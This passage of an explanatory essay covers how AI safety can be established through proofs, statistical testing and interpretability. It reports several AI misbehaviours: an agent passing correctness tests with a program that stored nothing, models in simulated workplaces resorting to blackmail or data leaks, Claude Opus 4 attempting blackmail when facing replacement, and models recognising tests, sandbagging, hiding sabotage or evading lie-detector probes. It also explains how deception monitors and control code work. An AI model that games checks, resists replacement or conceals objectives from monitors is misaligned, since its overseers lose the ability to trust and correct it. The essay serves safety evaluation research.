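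Loosening assumptions of this kind far enough always defeats the proof. As Bak and Tran note, no advice can protect a drone from a faster aircraft whose pilot is trying to hit it. A world model that allows such pilots is accurate, but nobody can prove the drone safe in it. Excluding them makes a proof possible, but the proof doesn't cover encounters with them. The modellers have to decide which pilot behaviour to allow, and they can only settle this with evidence about real traffic.

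Aviation has spent decades collecting that evidence. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes traffic models built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States, with separate models for helicopters, gliders, balloons and small drones. There may be too little data on new types of aircraft, in which case modellers have to rely on expert judgement. All this work goes into a world model that usually covers just two aircraft for about a minute.

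Even well-studied assumptions can fail. TCAS chooses its advice on the assumption that pilots will begin to follow it after five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instructions conflicted with their TCAS advice. A valid safety proof that assumed pilots follow TCAS advice would not have applied to that flight.

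The earlier bound on failure rates also applies here, because the proof assumes that the world model is accurate. If one intruder in 200 turns more sharply than the model allows, even a computer-checked proof cannot by itself justify claiming a failure rate below one in 200 encounters.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, make a similar argument about software written by AI agents. They distinguish a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, from a model gap, between the assumed conditions and the real ones. In one example, an agent had to speed up a data storage program. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing. The test data were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. Nobody had written down that the program must store what users give it, and the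 tests did not resemble real use.

This example is a warning for Guaranteed Safe AI, although Krentsel and colleagues do not discuss that proposal. The two aircraft in Bak and Tran's analysis were not searching for mistakes in the equations, but a capable AI system that searches for plans that a verifier will accept may well find ones that exploit an error in the world model, because those plans can look both safe and unusually effective. The model would then have to be most accurate in the situations its designers had not thought about.

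Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world. They recommend stating the important assumptions explicitly, monitoring them during use and revising them when they fail. For a collision-avoidance system, a monitor could measure how sharply each intruder turns and record every case outside the limits the proof covers. Engineers would then learn how often the proof did not apply, at least for the assumptions they monitored.

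## What behavioural evaluation can establish

Behavioural evaluation means running a component or a whole system on chosen inputs and judging its outputs without looking inside. Unlike a proof about an aircraft, it does not depend on a model of the world that may be wrong. It works on a network of any size, and it needs no definition of "pedestrian" in pixels as long as someone can judge each answer. But a test covers only the cases it contains, so evaluators need a rule for what they can claim about other cases after a series of passes.

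### How many passes a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each demand, independently of the other demands. The chance that it gets through N trials without failing is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np)

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p, an evaluator needs so many trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

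e^(−Np) ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| 1 in a million demands | 3 million demands |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The amount of testing required rises to about 4.7/p if the system fails once during the test, and 6.3/p if it fails twice. The 115,000 years of testing cited earlier for an airliner's software would give even odds of another billion hours without failure, and 95% confidence takes three times as long.

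Two 1993 papers argued that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability required of life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If the system only just met that target, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

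Testers can save time on a system that acts rarely. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 months. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and testers cannot change that rate, so they cannot save time this way.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't save enough time either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take more than 300,000 years.

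A third idea is to run three separately written versions and take a majority vote. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second, two versions fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Knight and Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared errors than would occur if the versions failed independently. The reason to expect shared mistakes is even more obvious for neural networks trained on the same images.

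### What earlier evidence can save

Engineers rarely start from total ignorance, so they might hope to combine a short test with what they already know. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much this helps. They described an engineer's initial belief about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the engineer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

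((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the system has run for 1,000 hours in testing without failing. One initial belief that would lead an engineer to conclude that the system meets the requirement has a = 0.11 and b = 837. Before the test, an engineer with that belief already gave the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raised this only to 50%. Littlewood and Strigini write that to believe this is a million-hour system after so short a test, "we must initially believe" that it is one.

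Earlier evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed when it gives engineers good reason to think a program has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby's case for shorter tests relies on such evidence. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their first paper, explains that good development practice is evidence for the "probability of perfection" but does not establish any particular failure rate above zero.

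Short control code may well be perfect, and its evaluators can use that possibility when they assess its reliability. Evaluators of a network that misjudges some of its test images cannot, because they already know it is imperfect. They can still use experience with an earlier version or a similar task, but they must show that this experience applies.

Littlewood and Strigini also object when readers say they set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim is possible. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it, and they have collected a lot about cars.

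### Driving as a test

About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) said driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. That distance is three divided by the death rate. Kalra and Paddock's full report for RAND, *Driving to Safety*, concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

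Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death.

Waymo's driverless cars have since driven about that far, covering more than 270 million miles in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo's figures, they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, and 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply the approximate counts below. The last column allows for chance variation in Waymo's count and treats the human rate as exact.

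| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 1,025 | 185 | 79% to 84% |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% |

Over a thousand expected injury crashes are enough to measure a reduction precisely, but the national rate implies only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would fall just short of RAND's distance, and one death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark for Waymo because it includes rural roads and long-distance driving, while Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

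Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested that testers measure crashes rather than wait for deaths, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of RAND's graph, measuring crashes would take only about a million miles.

This argument is sensible, and Waymo's low count of serious crashes strengthens it, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as a human driver's. A system could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still, in rare cases, fail to recognise a pedestrian and hit them at speed, as Uber's car did in Tempe. Such crashes would be so few that they would barely change the injury record.

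A total can also hide poor results in one place. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four areas, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's newer figures include only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have caused about 0.1 deaths over that distance at the national rate, so those miles alone provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes there.

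### What a software update does to the count

The 3/p rule applies to one unchanged system. If engineers retrain the network, the new version may behave differently anywhere in its operating domain, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free miles returns to zero.

Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, a single version would need about 16 months without an update to cover 275 million miles. If engineers replaced it after three months, it would have covered only a distance over which human driving results in about half a death on average.

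Evidence about injuries builds up again much faster than evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes in 50 million miles, so three months is plenty of time to tell whether a new version still has a fifth as many. An update therefore removes little of the evidence about common injuries but nearly all of the direct evidence about deaths.

In practice, engineers treat miles driven by earlier versions as partial evidence of a new version's safety, since it usually shares most of its design and data with the last one. They can support this by replaying recorded drives through both versions and examining every difference. But the recordings may not include the situations that cause rare fatal errors. Fixing a dangerous fault also makes the car safer while weakening the statistical evidence that it is safe.

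### What else the rule assumes

The test inputs must be a random sample of those the system will receive in use, unlike the evenly spread encounters in the ACAS Xu simulations. With language models, test questions may also have appeared in the training data, and a high score may then reflect that earlier exposure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this contamination as one of several reasons for caution about benchmark scores. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

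Attackers may also use the system, and they look for the inputs that random sampling is least likely to contain. Someone who tampers with training can plant a trigger, an unusual input that sets off unwanted behaviour, and ordinary testing may never include the trigger.

Somebody also has to recognise each failure. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable, but that engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that judges the results. If a test reveals only a share v of the failures that would occur in use, N passes support a weaker claim:

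p ≤ 3 / (Nv)

A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the number of trials needed. The judge can be a ruler for the taxiing aircraft, but for a language model's legal advice it may be another language model, whose own error rate needs measuring.

### Right once and right every time

The rule also assumes that trials are independent, and recent tests of language models show how this assumption can fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The team ran every question six times on each model.

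The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers. Their estimates for the five models averaged 86%.

If every answer had the same independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and got four tries in a row right for 97.5% of the questions, so its errors were mostly repeated misses on the same few questions.

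Repeating a question is therefore a poor substitute for asking a new one. Each model gave 3,264 answers. If a model's answers had all been correct and independent, the rule would support a claim of about one error in 1,100. If each question were counted only once, the rule would support a claim of only one in 180. Even three million correct answers, from asking 3,000 questions 1,000 times each, might support a claim no better than one error in 1,000.

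Testing a model on close variants of a question provides more new information than repeating the same question. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one version of a question only weakly predicted failure on the others. For the 12 best models, most families of four versions with any error had errors on just one version. A correct answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that the model will correctly answer another that looks almost the same to a person.

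The team kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the exam is harder than a random sample of easy questions, and these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. Individual volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions that remained in the final exam, but nobody measured whether they would be right 16 times in a row.

The results still matter for an agent that takes many steps. Kelly and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when it had to be right throughout. A buyer who compared only the single-try scores would badly underestimate the difference. Refusals count as errors in this measure and account for 4.4 points of Claude's shortfall. For a safety claim, evaluators would need to separate refusals from wrong answers, because a refusal, unlike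 a confident wrong answer, may be a safe failure.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because a test often contains clues that it is a test, such as invented company names or an unusually neat dilemma. An aircraft's steering formula, by contrast, produces the same command whether or not it is being tested.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites as evidence a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, which placed models from several leading developers in simulated workplaces where their goals conflicted with the company's. Models from across these developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data, and they distinguished tests from real deployment. In a similar simulation that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail when it had access to emails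 revealing that it was about to be replaced and that an executive was having an affair.

Such scenarios are built to provoke bad behaviour, so they do not show how often it would occur in an ordinary office. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly say that claims that models recognise tests need to state their conditions, denominators and scoring procedures explicitly. For example, a model might easily identify artificial dilemmas but be unable to tell a recorded customer request from a live one.

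The formula for missed failures shows how many more passes are needed when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it takes a situation to be real, and it recognises 90% of tests. Then v is 0.1, and it takes 30 million passes instead of three million to support a claim of one failure in a million demands. At 99% recognition it takes 300 million. If the model recognises every test, v is zero and no number of passes supports any claim.

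Evaluators can try to measure how well a model recognises tests by mixing records of tests with records of real use and asking the model which are which. A high score shows that the model can tell them apart, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model may detect the difference without reporting it. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, so evaluators have to measure any change in behaviour separately.

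Evidence from real use avoids the problem. Waymo's crash figures come from cars carrying passengers on public roads, so they measure the behaviour that matters. But this evidence is available only after deployment, when any failure can hurt someone. Waiting for it is reasonable when studying minor collisions, but unacceptable when the question is whether a system would help to build a weapon.

### Claims that something is absent

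Some safety claims concern the absence of a property rather than a failure rate. For example, a regulator may want to know that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues while appearing to pursue another. Seth and Sankarapu, who work at Lexsi Labs, argue that behavioural evidence cannot establish this.

They distinguish four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? |
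|---|---|
| The model's bias or sensitivity to specified changes stays within a limit | Yes |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes |
| The model has no hidden objective | No |
| The model does not deceive | No |

A capability is the easiest property to establish, because a single success, such as writing a working program, is enough. Testers can also bound the size of a bias by giving the model thousands of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the decisions.

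For a hidden objective, Seth and Sankarapu compare a model that has one but conceals it during evaluation with a model that never had one. Both can produce exactly the same record. No analysis of that record, however careful, can then tell an evaluator which model produced it. In terms of probability,

odds of hiding after the test = odds before × P(record if hiding) / P(record if not hiding)

If both models are equally likely to produce the record, the fraction is one and the odds do not change. An evaluator who gave a hidden objective a 10% chance before the test should still give it 10% afterwards, even if the model passed a million trials.

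The argument matters because laws have begun to require this kind of assurance. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They judge that California's SB-53 requires reports about catastrophic risk that outsiders cannot verify with their current access. They rate Singapore's AI Verify programme best because it is mostly limited to properties that testers can measure. These ratings involve judgement, and the pair checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

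One reply is that evaluators can get better at drawing out hidden behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu accept that closer access to models has improved such tests, but maintain that a model which suppresses the property would still produce the same test record as one that lacks it. That is true if the model conceals the property perfectly, but a real model may slip, so passing better tests is some evidence that it lacks the property. Suppose each of 20 independent tests has a 10% chance of exposing a model with a hidden objective. Such a model would pass them all about 12% of the time. An evaluator who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had a hidden objective should lower that estimate to about 1.3% after it passes all 20.

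This reduction is useful, so "cannot verify" is too strong if it means that behavioural tests provide no evidence of absence. But the calculation depends on each test having a 10% chance of exposing the objective, and evaluators cannot estimate that figure from the passes. They could estimate it by training models with known hidden objectives and counting how many a separate team finds. The estimate would apply to a new model only if that model hides its objective no better than the practice models did, and a more capable model might well hide it better. The calculation also assumes that the tests miss the objective independently of one another. If the model passes all 20 because it recognises the laboratory's style, they amount to one test, and the evaluator's initial 10% probability that the model has a hidden objective falls only to about 9%.

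Another reply is that regulators accept statistical bounds for aircraft and medical devices, and could do the same for AI. Seth and Sankarapu agree for measurable properties, but answer that the failure modes of aircraft are comparatively well known and physics limits what an aircraft may encounter, while a general-purpose model has no such limit. More fundamentally, a bound on failures in tests applies to real use only if the system behaves the same way in both, and a hidden objective is dangerous precisely when it makes the system behave differently in use.

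The same condition applies to the claims that Seth and Sankarapu consider safe to test. A model that recognised a bias audit could treat the paired applications equally and discriminate afterwards. There is less reason to expect this than to expect a model with a hidden objective to conceal it, so accepting the audit is reasonable, but behaviour alone does not justify trusting the audit more than a test for hidden objectives. The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is also a claim that something is absent. If a model repeatedly fails a task, it may be unable to do it, the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back.

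Certifiers can sometimes rely on a claim about the control code instead of a claim that the model has no hidden objective. If the code holds every payment over $500 for a person's approval, certifiers need not know whether the model has a hidden objective of making larger payments. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls bound risk but point out that legal requirements often concern the model itself. For those requirements, they want developers to add evidence from inside the network. They say they would change their minds if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behaviour alone.

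## What interpretability can establish

Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the network, which comes from interpretability, the study of a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Certifiers could use interpretability to detect a predefined property, to explain how a behaviour arises, or to help prove how often a network gives the right answer. Each use needs separate judgement, because a detector may work well even if nobody can explain why, and a convincing explanation may be too imprecise to prove anything.

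### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that is high when a property is present and low when it is absent. Engineers build one in five steps:

1. They collect examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers from a language model.
2. They run the model on each example and record the activations at one layer. A large model has several thousand of them for each piece of text.
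3. They find the weights w and the constant b for which the score s = w · h + b best separates the two groups. Here h is the list of activations.
4. They choose a threshold, and the probe raises an alarm when the score is above it.
5. They measure the error rates on examples that they did not use in the earlier steps.

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (1, 2) for honest answers and (3, 1) for deceptive ones. A simple choice of weights is the difference between the averages, (2, −1), with b = 0. The honest average scores 0 and the deceptive average scores 5, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 2.5. A new answer with activations (2.5, 1.5) scores 3.5 and raises an alarm.

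Testing a probe on new examples matters because a weighted sum of thousands of activations can fit almost any set of labels. With d activations, a probe can split up to d + 1 examples into any two groups, unless the examples line up in a special way. An engineer with 8,000 activations and 2,000 examples could assign the labels by tossing a coin and still get a perfect fit. The engineer would have to test the probe on new examples to find out that it had learned nothing.

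Even a probe that works on new examples shows only that the activations contain information about deception. The model may not use that information, or the probe may have detected something that accompanies deception in the examples, such as a nervous tone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of the field, urges researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

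Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) tested probes for deception on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on more realistic scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The team still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

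The 1% comes from chat unrelated to deception. An honest answer about a fraud investigation, or a villain's lines in a story, may well score higher. The researchers could label the deceptive answers because they had designed the scenarios that produced them. Deception that a model conceals from everyone has no labels, so nobody can directly measure how much of it a probe misses.

Probes can reveal things that outputs do not. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The reading from a probe for the intention to refuse a request dropped sharply during the reasoning, before the answer began. Someone who saw only the answer would not know that the model had been inclined to refuse.

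### What control code can do with an alarm

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million answers then divide as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if π is the share of deceptive answers, r the share of them that the probe catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

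P(deceptive given alarm) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Catching every deceptive answer would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%, because nearly all the alarms come from honest answers. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 honest answers. A stricter threshold can reduce false alarms, but it usually misses more deception. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 30,000 honest answers without a single alarm.

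An alarm still raises the probability of deception from 0.01% to 0.94%, and the absence of one lowers it to about one in 200,000. Control code can therefore use an alarm to trigger a response that does little harm when the alarm is false, such as delaying the action while a slower check runs. If that check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the two checks together will flag about 90 real cases and 100 false ones per million answers, few enough for people to investigate. A second probe on the same activations would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Comparing the model's statement with a bank record would provide more independent evidence.

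The control code should let an alarm from a probe add restrictions, but it should never remove restrictions because there was no alarm. For example, if an agent's control code holds every payment over $500 for approval, an alarm could make it hold a $200 payment too, but a low probe score should not make it release a $5,000 payment without approval. A proof that every payment over $500 needs approval then remains valid even if the probe is useless, because the proof holds for any score.

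Drastic responses, such as cancelling a task, need probes with far fewer false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest answers and the false alarms are independent, an agent that gives 100 honest answers during a task has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Code that cancelled the task at the first alarm would therefore stop most honest work.

Developers may also want to train the model until the lie detector stops raising alarms. In experiments, training against a lie detector has made models more honest or taught them to evade it, depending on how the training worked. After such training, the catch rate measured earlier no longer applies, and an absence of alarms is much weaker evidence of honesty.

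### Circuits, sparse autoencoders and patching

A probe can indicate that an answer is deceptive without showing how the model produced it. To find out how, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected parts of the network that carry out one behaviour. The search is easier if each part has a role that a person can name, but many neurons seem to have several unrelated roles. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron is involved in several.

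A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the mixture. It turns the activations h into a longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises having many entries of f active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If training succeeds, each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

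Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the answer. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies that part's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how the answer changes. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" 90% of the time, and "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" 2% of the time. If copying one layer's activations from the first run raises the 2% to 68%, those activations account for 66 of the 88 percentage points, or 75% of the difference.

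A part of a network may matter even if switching it off changes nothing. If either of two parts can produce a behaviour alone, the behaviour remains when only one is switched off, so a researcher who tests parts one at a time will wrongly dismiss both. Testing pairs would find them, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and larger groups of parts can be redundant in the same way.

Explanations can also conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two analyses of networks trained on the same algebraic task. Each seemed valid, but they proposed incompatible mechanisms. Other explanations have turned out to be incomplete or to match nothing in the network.

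### Blind audits of models with planted objectives

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately hidden in a language model. Its researchers trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team did not find it, and had no access to the weights or the training data.

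Seth and Sankarapu treat this as a success for interpretability. But the successful teams had two advantages over the team that failed, so the contest does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed. There were also only three successes in three attempts, which shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least 37%. If an evaluator initially put the probability of a hidden objective at 10%, an audit that found nothing would lower it to about 6.5% at a 37% detection rate, compared with about 0.6% at a 95% detection rate.

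Later work separates the two advantages better. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a digest of research from 2026, describes natural language autoencoders, in which one model turns activations into a written description and another rebuilds the activations from it. On an automated benchmark, auditing agents with this tool traced a planted model's behaviour to its goal of pleasing reward models, without access to the model's training data.

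The same tool helped researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They used it to trace unexpected replies in Russian to malformed training data, and they also found signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model's text never mentioned that it might be in a test. The noise level in ordinary use was 4%, so a result just above 5% would be weak evidence. But the readings changed as predicted when researchers made the tests more realistic, which suggests that the tool was measuring something real.

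Using interpretability tools during a test can also change the result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, discusses an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic used steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen pattern of activations while the model runs. When Anthropic partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. Steering alters the model, so 8% is not a failure rate for the released version, but the increase is a strong reason not to take the original 0% at face value.

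Other planted behaviours have been harder to find. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but a model that hides its sabotage would be harder to catch. In another contest, neither behavioural tests nor simple activation-based methods could consistently distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from models that were merely weak.

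### Where sparse autoencoders did worse than probes

Seth and Sankarapu list several studies in which sparse autoencoders, which were meant to make such searches more systematic, did worse than linear probes on practical tasks. Nanda's team reported in 2025 that when probes were used to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, those trained on ordinary activations worked better on unfamiliar kinds of request than those restricted to a small number of autoencoder features. According to Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), simple steering also worked better than more complex methods in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

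When a property has labelled examples, a probe can be expected to detect it better than an autoencoder. Engineers train the probe to find that property, but they train the autoencoder to rebuild activations, so it may split the property among many features or miss it. Barez and colleagues list other problems with autoencoders, including duplicated features, features that never activate, and features that differ each time someone retrains the autoencoder from a new random start. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because its features may suggest an objective that no one had thought to label.

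An autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations also loses information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction made a language model predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Commenters agreed that the loss was important but said that it is difficult to convert into computation. The autoencoders of 2024 therefore left out information that the model needed, and nobody could identify all of it.

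### The part that nobody has explained

An explanation can account for nearly everything a network does on average and still miss a dangerous response. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

y = x + 1000 ReLU(x − 0.999)

If all inputs are equally likely, the second term is zero 99.9% of the time and contributes only 0.1% of the average output. The explanation "y = x" is almost exactly right by that measure. But at x = 1 the second term doubles the output, from 1 to 2. If a safe output must stay below 1.5, the explanation misses every input that produces an unsafe one.

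A hidden objective could affect behaviour only in rare conditions, so finding a circuit for honest answers would not rule out another circuit for deceptive ones. To claim that no such circuit exists, an auditor would need to account for everything else in the network that could affect the answer, or at least bound its effect.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) did not expect current lines of research to produce a highly reliable way of evaluating or monitoring a superintelligent system, with or without interpretability. A common argument for interpretability, which Nanda once accepted, is that a deceptive system can control what it says but its internal processes would be much harder to fake. Nanda replied that this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability methods also make errors, researchers have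 no correct answers to check them against, and failing to find deception does not prove that there is none.

Nanda still wanted to use interpretability, alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards, because different methods may make different mistakes. Nanda also acknowledged that the argument depends on a forecast, and that large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

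One of the more hopeful replies to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. This would work for the small network above, because a program that computed y = x would be safe. In principle, it answers the completeness problem well, since nobody has to understand the part left out. But one reply pointed out that existing explanations covered perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts they addressed, and another warned that the part that seemed understood might carry unwanted information in the exact values of its activations.

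Another commenter argued that if each generation of models helps to align the next, developers need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, and do not need a complete inventory. That is easier than proving that deception is absent, but it requires a measure that works equally well on successive models. If a new model deceives twice as often as the last and the measure detects only a quarter as large a share of its deception, measured deception falls by half.

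### The debate in late 2026

Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had been too pessimistic. He had helped find some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it. The neuron for cats and cars, for example, responded to a V shape that the two have in common. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of the neuron roles examined had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. His 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

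If these results hold up, auditors could study a network's own neurons instead of relying on an autoencoder's approximation. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. A model of this size has more than a million neurons, so if even 2% were unexplained, that would be tens of thousands of neurons. Knowing what each neuron responds to also does not show what they do in combination.

Other researchers disagreed about how much had changed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's probably measure different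 things, because naming the job of most neurons is much easier than explaining how a model arrives at its answers.

The choice of test data matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that Goodfire could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model while increasing its prediction error by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that a few strong activations account for most of the model's accuracy on typical text. But according to the post, researchers took up interpretability partly to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. As in the small network above, a part that hardly affects average performance can determine what happens in a rare case.

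Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand whole networks. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Activation monitors may have to catch what text monitors would miss. The team also investigates why models attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions, but these investigations aren't meant to prove that nothing else will go wrong.

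Barez and colleagues think it remains unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had already described many of the unsolved problems, which Seth and Sankarapu think may be tractable in principle. Cammarata is more optimistic about solving them but says the new results are not a full solution. None of these positions would justify accepting a clean interpretability audit as proof that a model has no hidden objective.

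### Turning an explanation into a proof

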